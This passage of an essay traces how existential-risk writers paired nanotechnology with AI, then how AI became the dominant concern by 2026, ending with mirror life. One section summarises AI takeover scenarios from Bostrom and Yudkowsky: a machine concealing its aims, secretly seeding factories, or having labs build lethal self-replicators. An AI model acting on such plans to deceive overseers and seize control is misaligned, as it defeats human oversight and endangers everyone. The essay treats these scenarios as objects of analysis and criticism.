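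A broader version of the explanation is runaway growth, in which a process makes something that speeds it up. Examples are factories that build factories and minds that design better minds. This explanation still applied after Phoenix and Drexler dropped free-living replicators from their proposals, because the number of factories could keep doubling.

Runaway growth explains how something that starts small could threaten the whole planet, but many dangers besides nanotechnology and AI involve it. In his 1996 article, Leslie feared that warming would release methane, which would cause more warming. He also described a lump of quark matter from a particle accelerator that might turn everything it touched into more quark matter until it had consumed the Earth. Such a lump resembles grey goo much more than a superintelligence does.

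### Whether each technology would bring the other

Drexler had argued that assemblers and AI would each hasten the other, and several later writers agreed with at least half of this. Joy expected molecular electronics to provide enough computing power for intelligent robots. Phoenix and Treder included "radically enhanced intelligences" among the dangers of molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky described how each technology could influence the other. Bostrom thought that anyone estimating the total risk would want to know, among other things, whether superintelligence would arrive before advanced nanotechnology.

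The connection also appears in work published after these four. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) assess how atomically precise manufacturing, a later name for molecular nanotechnology, would affect society. AI is one of the six areas they consider, along with material wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance and space travel.

This connection does not seem to explain the grouping, because the writers who believed in it most strongly did not put the two technologies closest together. Leslie saw very little connection but listed them next to each other, while the 2008 volume, which includes Yudkowsky's detailed account of how they might interact, has them in separate parts.

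The connection also isn't unique to nanotechnology and AI. Bostrom thought medical nanotechnology might eventually end worries about biological weapons, which links nanotechnology to biology just as directly. Causal dependence explains well why Bostrom and Yudkowsky cared so much about which technology arrived first, but it can't explain why Leslie listed both.

### Dangers without a record

Neither technology has caused a disaster on the scale these authors feared, so nobody could estimate the risk by counting past cases, as people can for asteroids. Bostrom cites an estimate that an object at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. That is a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century, though such an impact might not kill everyone.

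On nanotechnology, he could only ask how much harder it is to design a reliable global defence than a replicator that can survive in the wild, and how long governments could keep assemblers under strict control. Neither question had an established answer, though an engineer might have an informed opinion on the first and a diplomat on the second.

All four works had this problem. Leslie didn't sort his dangers by how much evidence supported them, and Quill and Quire's reviewer observed that he took supernovas and nanotechnology disasters as seriously as philosophical arguments about determinism and ethical values.

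The lack of a historical record helps explain how the two technologies could rank so high. Researchers can use evidence of past impacts to set a reasonable upper limit on the probability of a fatal asteroid, but they have no such evidence for replicators. Cremer and Kemp see the same pattern in later research, where AI often takes priority over climate change even though scientists know far more about the climate.

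However, a lack of evidence permits low estimates as easily as high ones. A sceptic could have put the risk from assemblers at one in a million without contradicting any data. Other dangers on the lists, including hostile extraterrestrials and the shutdown of a simulated universe, also have no track record.

Neither technology had a record, but Drexler's proposals for nanotechnology were specific enough for Freitas to calculate how much heat replicators would produce, and for the National Research Council to ask about error rates. Nobody could do a comparable calculation about a superintelligence's goals.

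People in the field have not always been careful with these numbers. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard (2020) concluded that no single method is best and found that researchers often repeat figures from poor applications of a method when better ones exist. Beard and Torres (2024), in their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, say that Rees's 50% has little scientific value, though they credit it with attracting attention to the subject.

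### Who read whom

The lists also had many of the same sources. Leslie drew on Drexler and Moravec. Joy read Drexler, Moravec and Kurzweil, and quoted Leslie's estimate of the risk of extinction.

Bostrom's sources are the easiest to trace because his paper has numbered references. In his two entries on nanotechnology, he cites two books by Drexler, papers by Merkle, Freitas and Gubrud, and two documents from the Foresight Institute. The only other source is a book on strategy by the economist Thomas Schelling. All of these authors except Schelling worked on molecular nanotechnology or took its feasibility seriously. For superintelligence, Bostrom cites Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, an online discussion of Vinge's ideas and an earlier paper of his own. He doesn't cite Good, whose argument Vinge had quoted.

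Bostrom called Leslie's book excellent and used it for facts about plutonium and mass extinctions, but he didn't rely on it for nanotechnology. Leslie, Freitas, Gubrud, Treder and Ćirković commented on Bostrom's draft, and Bostrom also thanked Joy for discussions. Six years later, Ćirković co-edited the 2008 volume and Treder co-wrote its chapter on nanotechnology. Yudkowsky, whom Bostrom had cited on badly programmed superintelligence, wrote its chapter on AI.

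Nanotechnology and AI seem to have been central to Bostrom's paper from the beginning. In the abstract he sent to a mailing list in May 2001, the first dangers he mentioned were "nanotech systems and machine intelligence". The published abstract mentions nuclear holocaust and other well-known threats first.

Rees's influences are harder to establish. His prologue names the same three technologies as Joy's article, he adapted Good's line about the last invention, and he gave a short chapter to the doomsday argument that Leslie had championed. Rees also influenced Leslie, whose 1999 paper refers to a recent book by Rees, the Astronomer Royal, on the danger of high-energy experiments. Rees (2008) later wrote the foreword to the 2008 volume.

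The literature on existential risk was very small. The historian Thomas Moynihan, in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, recalls finding hundreds of books on the history of the apocalypse but none on the history of human extinction. As late as 2009, Bostrom counted only three serious recent books and one major paper on existential risk. With so few authors, what a handful of people had read could determine what went on every list.

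Four lists that share their sources are much weaker evidence than four independent ones. Suppose a careful author is twice as likely to list a danger if it is real as if it is not, and you initially think there is a 1% chance that it is real. Four authors who listed it independently would multiply the odds by 16 and raise the probability to about 14%. If three of them copied the first, the odds would only double, and the probability would be about 2%.

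The truth is somewhere in between, because the later authors could have rejected what they read. Rees largely did. He gave the two technologies half a sentence in his prologue, and most of his concern was about biology. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Elites Against Extinction* counts him among the "acolytes" of existential risk research, which describes his 2003 book poorly.

The lists provide less independent support for worrying about nanotechnology than about AI. Almost everything in them about assemblers comes from Drexler and people who worked on his ideas. Concern about machines has several origins, including Good's argument about design and Moravec's trends in computing power. Beard and Torres trace the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler, more than 120 years before *Engines of Creation*.

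Authors closer to Drexler's circle also tended to give nanotechnology more weight. Bostrom, who first presented his paper to the Foresight Institute, put nanotechnology at the top of his list. Leslie and Rees had no such connection, and Leslie thought grey goo was probably centuries away. Three authors are too few to show whether Bostrom absorbed the enthusiasm of the people around him or knew more about the subject.

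### Hopes for the same technologies

Shared reading does not explain why the writers everyone read had chosen these technologies. Beard and Torres suggest that fears about the technologies grew out of hopes for them. They date the field's beginning to Bostrom's 2002 paper and connect it to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to move beyond their biological limits. The technologies that transhumanists needed were also dangerous. For instance, a nanofactory might bring enormous abundance, but its owner could also use it to make weapons. People who studied the benefits in the 1990s gradually became aware of the harms.

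Nanotechnology and AI attracted people who wanted to build them, and those people had thought hard about what could go wrong. Vacuum decay would destroy everything and has no recorded precedent, but it is of no use to anyone. The other explanations don't account for this difference.

Leslie and Joy both learned about these technologies from enthusiasts but didn't share their hopes. Leslie objected to people who wanted machines to replace humanity, and Joy wanted to give up the technologies altogether. Other people's hopes for the technologies may therefore have influenced which risks they listed.

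Shared sources, and the hopes behind them, best explain why all four works include both technologies. Because neither technology had a track record, Bostrom could rank them above better-understood dangers. This doesn't show that the fears were mistaken, since people can discover a real danger while looking for something they want.

### Criticism of the categories

In a critique that first appeared in 2021, Cremer and Kemp argue that such values not only drew attention to certain technologies but also shaped the field's definitions and categories. The approach they call techno-utopian combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism holds that people should create as much well-being as possible, including by adding happy people to the universe. Strong longtermism holds that in some decisions the effect on the far future should matter most. They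 think that few people in the world hold this combination of views and that a field concerned with everybody's survival shouldn't depend on it.

They also object to dividing existential risks from other catastrophes. They doubt that anyone can say which disasters would change humanity's course forever, since economists struggle to forecast national output a year ahead. And they complain that the lists confuse risks with hazards. Researchers who study floods and earthquakes also ask who is exposed to the hazard, how vulnerable those people are, and whether the response might make matters worse.

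Their example is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying might not be a global threat by itself, but if a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption stopped it for long enough, the warming it had prevented could arrive very quickly. A disaster like this, which depends on a combination of events, doesn't fit easily into a list with one entry per hazard.

Cremer and Kemp trace the focus on hazards to a belief that technology will advance whatever people do. On that view, if assemblers are inevitable, there is little point in asking who wants them and why. As a counterexample, they cite weather modification, where governments did hold back. The United States tried to extend the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, but a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research.

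The works themselves support several replies. Leslie and Joy feared the same technologies as Bostrom without sharing his hopes, so his values can't be the only reason for including these technologies. The charge of ignoring politics is also too strong for nanotechnology. Much of Bostrom's first entry is about an arms race between states, and he wanted governments to build an international system that could prevent such races instead of seeking security through their own strength. The 2008 editors had defended including risks that are hard to measure, on the grounds that these may be among the largest. Cremer and Kemp accept that the subject will always involve speculation, and they don't want researchers to stop studying hazards.

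Bostrom's values probably affected how prominent each technology was in his paper more than whether he included it. All his entries on nanotechnology are bangs, which almost anyone would consider disasters. Much of the danger he saw in AI was among the shrieks, where the loss is measured against a desirable posthuman future. Someone who cared only about extinction would therefore find nanotechnology more prominent in the paper, and AI less prominent, than someone who shared his hopes.

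### Sorting by mechanism

Beard and Torres point out that Leslie, Bostrom and the 2008 editors all defined individual risks by what would cause them. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle, Rees and colleagues proposed instead describing a disaster by the vital system it damages, the way the damage spreads around the world, and the failure that let it happen. An asteroid impact, for example, damages the food supply. The damage spreads through dust that blocks out the Sun, and the disaster happens because people could not deflect the asteroid.

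The paper tests the scheme on eight scenarios it describes as familiar and plausible, which include weaponised AI but not nanotechnology. The table below applies the same method to the dangers in the earlier works.

| Danger | What it damages first | How it spreads | Most similar danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicators that eat living matter | Ecosystems and food | Copying, helped by wind and water | An engineered organism |
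| Airborne replicators that block sunlight | Food | Copying and wind | An asteroid impact or volcanic eruption |
| War with weapons from nanofactories | Cities, power and water supplies, government | Alliances and military networks | Nuclear war |
| Superintelligence with the wrong goal | Whatever stands in its way | Computer networks, then any other means it finds | A cyberattack, at least to begin with |

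Nanotechnology no longer appears as a single danger, and none of its three forms is most similar to AI. This has practical advantages. Avin and colleagues note that ways of producing food without sunlight would help after an asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, so these methods may deserve more money than any one of those risks would justify. The same methods might also keep people alive while they cleared airborne replicators, but research on assemblers would be unlikely to suggest that precaution.

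The third part of the scheme can also separate cases that look identical in the table. Avin and colleagues distinguish a pandemic that follows poor monitoring of animal diseases from one that follows a laboratory accident, even if the two viruses spread in the same way. The earlier authors had similarly distinguished nanotechnology accidents from deliberate misuse.

The scheme works less well for superintelligence. If people protected one system, an intelligent machine might attack another to reach its goals, whereas dust from an asteroid can't change its method when people find a new source of food. If Yudkowsky was right about such machines, people would have to prevent the disaster at its source, by getting the machine's goals right or not building it. A category based on the cause is still more useful for that purpose.

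## How AI became the greater concern, 2009 to 2026

Respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey thought nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI equally likely to end humanity. By the early 2020s, several well-known lists of global risks had no separate entry for nanotechnology, while AI had become a standard entry. Published estimates of the two risks diverged between 2014 and 2020. Donors began to spend substantial sums on AI safety in 2015, and governments began to address the danger from AI in 2023.

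### Probability estimates

Lists of existential risks still grouped nanotechnology with superintelligence several years after the 2008 volume. In one sentence of *Existential Risk* (2013), Bostrom named advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence as sources of significant existential risks. Sandberg's *The five biggest threats to human existence* (2014) put superintelligence third and nanotechnology fourth, behind nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

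Sandberg calculated a probability only for nuclear war. He assumed that a crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis occurs once every 69 years and has a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war, which gives odds of about 1 in 200 a year. He wrote that nobody can judge the likelihood of an existential disaster from nanotechnology, and he described superintelligence as the risk on his list "most likely to either be massive or just a mirage". Because he gave no numbers for either, the order in which he ranked them, third and fourth, means little.

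Like Phoenix and Treder, he feared unstable arms races more than grey goo. He also feared a "smart poison" that seeks out its victims, and tiny surveillance robots that could keep a population obedient.

*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), which the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation produced with Bostrom's institute at Oxford, gave the two technologies very different numbers. Its compilers searched the academic literature, compared the result with the priorities of leading organisations, and held two expert workshops in January 2014. They thanked Drexler, among others. The report classed nanotechnology, AI and synthetic biology together as "emerging" risks, nearly the same trio Joy had named.

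The foundation gave two probabilities for most risks, usually over 100 years. One was for an "infinite impact", in which all human life ends, or civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. The other was for the "infinite threshold", a disaster large enough to start a chain of events that could lead to an infinite impact. For nanotechnology, the figures were 0.01% for the infinite impact and 0.8% for the threshold. For AI, they were "0-10%" for both, since most experts assumed that an AI capable of causing a disaster that large would also be capable of causing an infinite impact.

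The foundation's figure of 0.01% for nanotechnology is hard to explain. One of its cited sources was the 2008 survey, whose median estimate for extinction by nanotechnology weapons was 5%. The foundation's figure is 500 times lower, although it covers a slightly longer period and also counts collapses that leave survivors. Doubts about chemistry can't be the reason, because the foundation thought it very unlikely that every path to atomically precise manufacturing would fail. It called all its figures placeholders and did not show how it had combined its sources.

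The foundation's estimate for AI is a range that starts at zero, so it does not strictly put AI above nanotechnology. The foundation called AI the risk about which the least was known, and noted that the only estimates came from a small group, many of them passionate about the subject.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each danger would destroy humanity's long-term potential within 100 years. The figures are his own judgements. He gave unaligned AI about 1 in 10, and all dangers together 1 in 6, or about 17%. Fodor (2020) points out in a critical review that AI accounts for roughly 10 of those 17 percentage points and engineered pandemics for another 3. Fodor thinks Ord set both far too high.

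Nanotechnology has no separate entry in Ord's table. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* explains that he included it under "other anthropogenic risks", with dystopian governments, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Ord put the whole group at about 1 in 50, so his estimate for nanotechnology can be at most 2%, a fifth of his figure for AI. If the five risks were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.4%, four times the 1 in 1,000 he gave nuclear war. The lack of a separate entry therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Ord thought the risk from nanotechnology was negligible.

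Ord said that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives ranges of about 3% to 30% for AI and 0.7% to 6% for the mixed group. The ranges overlap, but nanotechnology could match AI only if Ord's estimate was too high for AI and too low for the group, and nanotechnology made up most of the group's risk.

The other large source of estimates is a forecasting tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters" with good records on short-range questions. The 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, but the two groups still disagreed widely at the end. Longterm Wiki gives the median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 3% among the specialists and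 0.38% among the superforecasters. The tournament concentrated on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and its main results include no figure for nanotechnology.

The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that summer. This is a reason to trust their view of AI progress less. But *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate over 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Neither result is strong evidence about who is right on extinction, since a forecaster can misjudge how quickly machines learn mathematics and still be right about whether they will kill everyone. The institute says in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that it will use questions resolving in 2030 to test whether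 people who forecast well over five to eight years also hold distinctive views about existential risk.

More recent figures are higher, but they come from less representative groups. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit on existential security, many of them leaders in AI safety, gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The next month, researchers surveyed people who had come to a Harvard event about a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, after the event, 89 of them gave a median of 70% for extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded. Someone who expected governments to intervene could answer 70% and still think the actual risk much lower.

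The main estimates use different definitions, which the table sets out.

| Estimate | What it covers | AI | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 5% for weapons, 0.5% for an accident |
| Twelve-risk list, 2015 | Extinction or permanent collapse within 100 years | 0–10% | 0.01% |
| Ord, 2020 | Loss of humanity's long-term potential within 100 years | 10% | Part of a group with 2% |
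| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 3% | No figure |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | No figure |

Only the 2008 and 2022 rows use the same definition, and the figure for AI fell between them. Different people gave the estimates, so the fall doesn't show that anyone became less worried. Still, AI could become the greater concern without any general rise in the estimates for AI, because nanotechnology had dropped out of the comparison. The 2022 tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures predate most of the public alarm.

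### Research and funding

When Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the programmer Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, they named nanotechnology among the possible causes of extinction, along with AI, biotechnology and climate change. The centre's later work focused more on AI than on nanotechnology. *The Era of Global Risk*, a 2023 collection that Rees co-edited, has one chapter on the history of AI safety research and another on military AI, but none on nanotechnology. The Oxford volume of 2008 had one chapter on AI and one on nanotechnology.

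In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new charity, which used it for research on keeping AI beneficial. The following month, a newspaper reported on the twelve-risk list under the headline *Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology 'threaten civilisation'*. The headline still paired the two technologies, but the famous people cited in the article, Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, had warned about AI.

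Open Philanthropy, then still part of GiveWell, considered both technologies as possible causes to fund at about this time. Its 2015 review of atomically precise manufacturing found little agreement about whether the technology was feasible, or how and when anyone would develop it. Only a few small non-profits worked on it explicitly. The review suggested that a donor might fund research to settle whether the technology was feasible, or policy work on its military uses. Open Philanthropy made AI a major programme but not atomically precise manufacturing, and in 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI.

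There was some basis for the two decisions. A donor worried about AI could pay computer scientists to study existing systems that already did things their designers had not intended, whereas there were no nanofactories to test. The experts whom Open Philanthropy consulted also thought that somebody who watched nanotechnology closely would probably see dangerous abilities coming, unless a secret project developed them. If they are right, waiting adds little risk as long as somebody keeps watching.

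Nanotechnology came and went in the Global Challenges Foundation's later reports. The contents list of its *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018* has chapters on AI and on cooling the planet by technical means, but none on nanotechnology. The 2020 edition also has a chapter on AI but none on nanotechnology. Nanotechnology returned in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021*, which has two pages on its risks and opportunities and seven on AI. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025) covers five dangers, including AI in military decision-making, but not nanotechnology.

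A danger's omission from such a report is only weak evidence that it is improbable. The latest edition's five dangers include asteroids, to which the foundation had given odds of about one in a million over a century, but natural pandemics have no separate entry. Editors may choose a subject because it is in the news or because governments can act on it. But a danger that nobody writes about gets no new estimates. By June 2026, when it published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed a standing panel about AI eight times. Estimates for nanotechnology are still based largely on one round of guesses from 2008.

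Drexler, who had done the most to make nanotechnology a subject of concern, also turned to AI. He joined Bostrom's institute and in 2019 published a long report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, in which he argued that companies could get the benefits of very capable AI from many specialised services, without needing to build one general agent with goals of its own.

### Government attention

Official bodies examined molecular manufacturing in a British review in 2004 and an American one in 2006, then lost interest. In the late 2010s the United States Department of Energy paid for some research on atomically precise manufacturing, but as a way to save energy in industry.

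AI entered official discussion of extinction much later. CSER drew attention to a passage in the 2015 risk report of the World Economic Forum, which gave synthetic biology and artificial intelligence as examples of new fundamental capabilities and said that some of the resulting risks could be existential. The Forum is not a government, but ministers attend its meetings. The passage does not mention nanotechnology, which would once have been an obvious third example.

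The turning point came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. Drexler, Joy and Yudkowsky had grouped AI with nanotechnology. The statement instead grouped it with two dangers that governments already had officials working on, which probably made it easier for ministers to take up.

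In November, 28 countries and the European Union declared at Bletchley Park in England that the most advanced AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. An international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio then wrote a report on AI safety for governments. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

In 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic risks. It listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies". The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment, published in 2024, and narrowed the last category to AI, whereas anyone given the same task twenty years earlier would have had to consider assemblers.

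The AI risk that governments discuss is also broader than the one in the early lists. Rockström and colleagues' volume discusses armed forces that let machines take part in decisions about war. This is closer to the unstable arms race that Gubrud and Phoenix feared from nanofactories than to Bostrom's calculator or Yudkowsky's smiling faces. Some of the old concern about nanotechnology has therefore survived as a concern about AI.

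### Molecular manufacturing in 2026

Nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory. Researchers have made progress in several neighbouring fields, none of which yet resembles a factory.

One group of researchers places atoms with the tip of a scanning probe, a method the National Research Council described in 2006. In 2022 an Australian team used it to make a small quantum circuit. The method puts atoms where the designers want them, but it is slow, needs a prepared surface and produces a single kind of device. From 2008 the physicist Philip Moriarty led a British project to test some of the reactions that Freitas and Merkle had proposed for building in diamond, but the project didn't produce a machine that can build in diamond.

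Chemists have made moving molecular parts in solution, and three of them won the Nobel Prize in 2016 for molecular machines such as motors and shuttles. In 2017 David Leigh's group at Manchester reported a molecule with an arm that they could switch between positions to make any one of four versions of a product. It was literally a programmable molecular machine, but the chemists gave it instructions by adding chemicals to the flask, and it could not have built a copy of itself.

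The most rapid progress has been in proteins. In his first paper, in 1981, Drexler proposed that engineers first learn to design proteins, then use them to build better machines. The obstacle was predicting how a chain of amino acids would fold. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold largely solved that problem for natural proteins in 2020, and David Baker's laboratory in Seattle used similar software to design proteins that do not occur in nature. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for both achievements.

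This is the second half of Drexler's loop, in which AI speeds up molecular design, and it arrived much as he expected in 1986. But a designed protein is soft and usually works in water, and making one is a long way from making a rigid machine that builds others. AI has made the enzyme-like chemistry that Smalley accepted in his dispute with Drexler much easier. Smalley's "very, very short list" of reactions that work dependably without water is still too short to run a factory.

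AI-assisted design has increased concern about molecular technology, mainly in biology. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic published frameworks for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Both frameworks treat help with biological weapons as a central concern, and neither has a category for molecular manufacturing. The choice is reasonable because someone with a design for a harmful protein or virus can already order many of the materials, while no existing tool could build a nanofactory from a design.

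### Nanotechnology as a tool of AI

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than any other work to bring the danger from AI to a wide audience. Nanotechnology had topped Bostrom's 2002 list of bangs, but in the book it appears mainly as something a superintelligence might invent and use.

Bostrom described how a machine might take over in stages. It would first become better than its programmers at improving itself. It would then hide its aims while it prepared, and strike only when people could no longer stop it. In one of his examples, the machine has secretly spread tiny factories around the world, which all at once produce nerve gas or insect-like robots that hunt people down. He warned that a real superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any he could describe.

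Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2008, but in a volume with a separate chapter about nations fighting each other with nanotechnology. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has no such chapter, so a reader who came to the subject through it would learn about molecular machines as a weapon used by an AI and might never hear of the arms race Gubrud described.

In a widely read 2022 essay, Yudkowsky gave a more specific version. An AI would email instructions to laboratories that make proteins to order and persuade somebody to mix the results. The proteins would form crude machines, which would build "diamondoid bacteria". These would copy themselves using sunlight and air, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. Their use of sunlight and air resembles that of the airborne replicators Freitas considered in 2000.

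A physicist who blogs as titotal objected in 2023 that hardly anyone was working on such machines, that the evidence for them was mostly simulations, and that even a brilliant designer would need many experiments to get one working. This repeats the National Research Council's point about prediction. It is a good objection to the story as told, because an AI that has to run years of experiments needs laboratories, money and human helpers, and each gives people a chance to notice it.

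Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies less on diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares point to living cells as proof that self-copying molecular machines are possible. A tree, for example, uses sunlight to build itself largely out of air. In their fictional account of a takeover, the AI uses an engineered virus, and more advanced technology comes later. They insist that the details don't matter, because someone playing chess against a much stronger opponent can predict the loss without predicting the moves.

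The chess comparison deals with the objection that one particular technology may be impossible, but not with the objection that building things takes time. A chess player can make any legal move immediately, whereas a superintelligence in a data centre would begin with very few ways to act on the physical world. How quickly it could gain more depends partly on whether assemblers are possible.

The feasibility of molecular manufacturing plays a much smaller role in concerns about AI than it did in 2002. It still affects how much warning people would have of a hostile AI, but it no longer determines whether they should worry about one.

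### Weighing the causes

Rapid progress in AI is the obvious explanation for this shift. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field grew quickly afterwards. In 2022 ChatGPT let anyone converse with a machine. The timing fits governments' behaviour very well, because the statement of May 2023 and the Bletchley declaration both came within a year of ChatGPT's release.

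Progress in AI explains the earlier estimates less well. The foundation that published the twelve-risk list in 2015 believed that nobody could yet simulate even a simple version of AI, so advances in image recognition were not its reason for reducing its estimate for nanotechnology to 0.01%. Progress may have mattered more to donors, who could see that companies were hiring researchers and buying laboratories.

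A second explanation is that molecular manufacturing made so little progress. This should lower anyone's estimate, but only gradually. Suppose somebody in 2003 saw a 50% chance that someone would build an assembler in the next 40 years, with every year equally likely, and a 50% chance that nobody would build one this century. By 2015, after 12 years without an assembler, the first probability would have fallen to 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.85), and by 2026 it would be about 30%. Anyone who had been more confident of early success, as Phoenix was, should have lowered their estimate further, but a decade of little progress can't reasonably justify a fall from 5% to 0.01%.

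The way people categorized disasters may explain more. Once they came to see nanotechnology as a tool of AI, they counted a disaster in which a superintelligence uses nanomachines as an AI disaster. They also expected a superintelligence that turned out well to protect people from nanotechnology. The twelve-risk list includes "the risks of the technologies that AIs would make possible" under AI, and the Global Challenges Foundation adds that such a powerful intelligence could easily combat most of the other dangers. On this reasoning, nanotechnology needs a separate entry only for the case in which it arrives before superintelligence.

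An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that nanotechnology weapons carry a 5% risk if they arrive before superintelligence and no separate risk if they arrive afterwards. If they have an even chance of arriving first, nanotechnology contributes a risk of 2.5%. If AI then advances so fast that this chance falls to 1 in 20, the contribution falls tenfold, to 0.25%, without any new findings about chemistry.

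Progress in AI therefore raised estimates of the risk from AI and lowered those for nanotechnology, because AI looked closer and nanotechnology would have less time to do harm on its own. This also explains why nanotechnology often disappeared from lists instead of moving down them, which slow progress in nanotechnology alone does not explain. The reasoning depends on Bostrom's assumption that a good superintelligence would remove the danger, which is doubtful if several rival governments each have one.

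The remaining explanation is that AI had more organisations dedicated to it. Yudkowsky's institute, founded in 2000, had worked on AI from the start, and university centres and company safety teams joined it in the 2010s. Phoenix and Treder's small nanotechnology centre had no comparable successors. Organisations employ people who write papers, answer surveys and advise ministers, so a subject with many of them will look more important than one with few. For example, the 59 people surveyed in February 2026 were attendees of a summit on existential security, which most people who think AI is harmless would not attend.

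Funding can't be the original cause, because donors had to be worried before they would pay, but it probably kept the difference growing. Bostrom's book and Musk's gift came within six months of each other, when AI could do little that frightened the public. The organisations that followed had arguments and recommendations ready when ChatGPT appeared. If a laboratory demonstrated a working molecular assembler, governments would find far fewer people to advise them.

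### Mirror life

In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists, including the biologists Kate Adamala and John Glass, warned in *Science* against creating mirror life. They supported the warning, a new version of the oldest fear about nanotechnology, with a technical report of about 300 pages.

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed but would work in the same way as an ordinary one. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to it. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it.

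Food would be the main limit on a mirror bacterium's growth, because it could not use much of what ordinary bacteria eat. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, are identical to their mirror images, and a mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium would need very little besides sunlight. The scientists feared that such an organism could spread through soil, oceans and bodies, and cause fatal infections in many plants and animals, including people. They thought building one would take at least a decade and a great deal of money. Critics replied that the danger was too remote and uncertain to justify broad limits on research.

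The mirror bacteria scenario closely resembles grey goo, and Leslie's "green scum disaster" of 1996 was almost the same idea. Three of the main objections to grey goo are weaker for mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium would use the chemistry of life, in water, so Smalley's doubts don't apply to it. Freitas's careless engineer had no half-finished goo to complete, but the design for a mirror bacterium is the mirror image of any ordinary bacterium. Drexler and Phoenix saw no legitimate reason to build a free-living replicator, but several scientists had wanted to make mirror cells out of curiosity or to manufacture drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

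An accident is therefore a more serious possibility with mirror life than it was with nanomachines. A laboratory might build a fragile mirror cell for good reasons, and somebody else could use what it had learned to make a hardier one. The paper proposed that nobody should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders should refuse to pay for the attempt. It would let chemists keep making single mirror molecules, which can't reproduce.

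This is close to what Joy called relinquishment, but it is more likely to succeed than his version. Few people stand to profit from a mirror bacterium, and making one will take rare skills and years of work, so researchers can stop before they have much to lose. Adamala had a grant to work towards a mirror cell, but gave up that line of research before she helped to write the warning.
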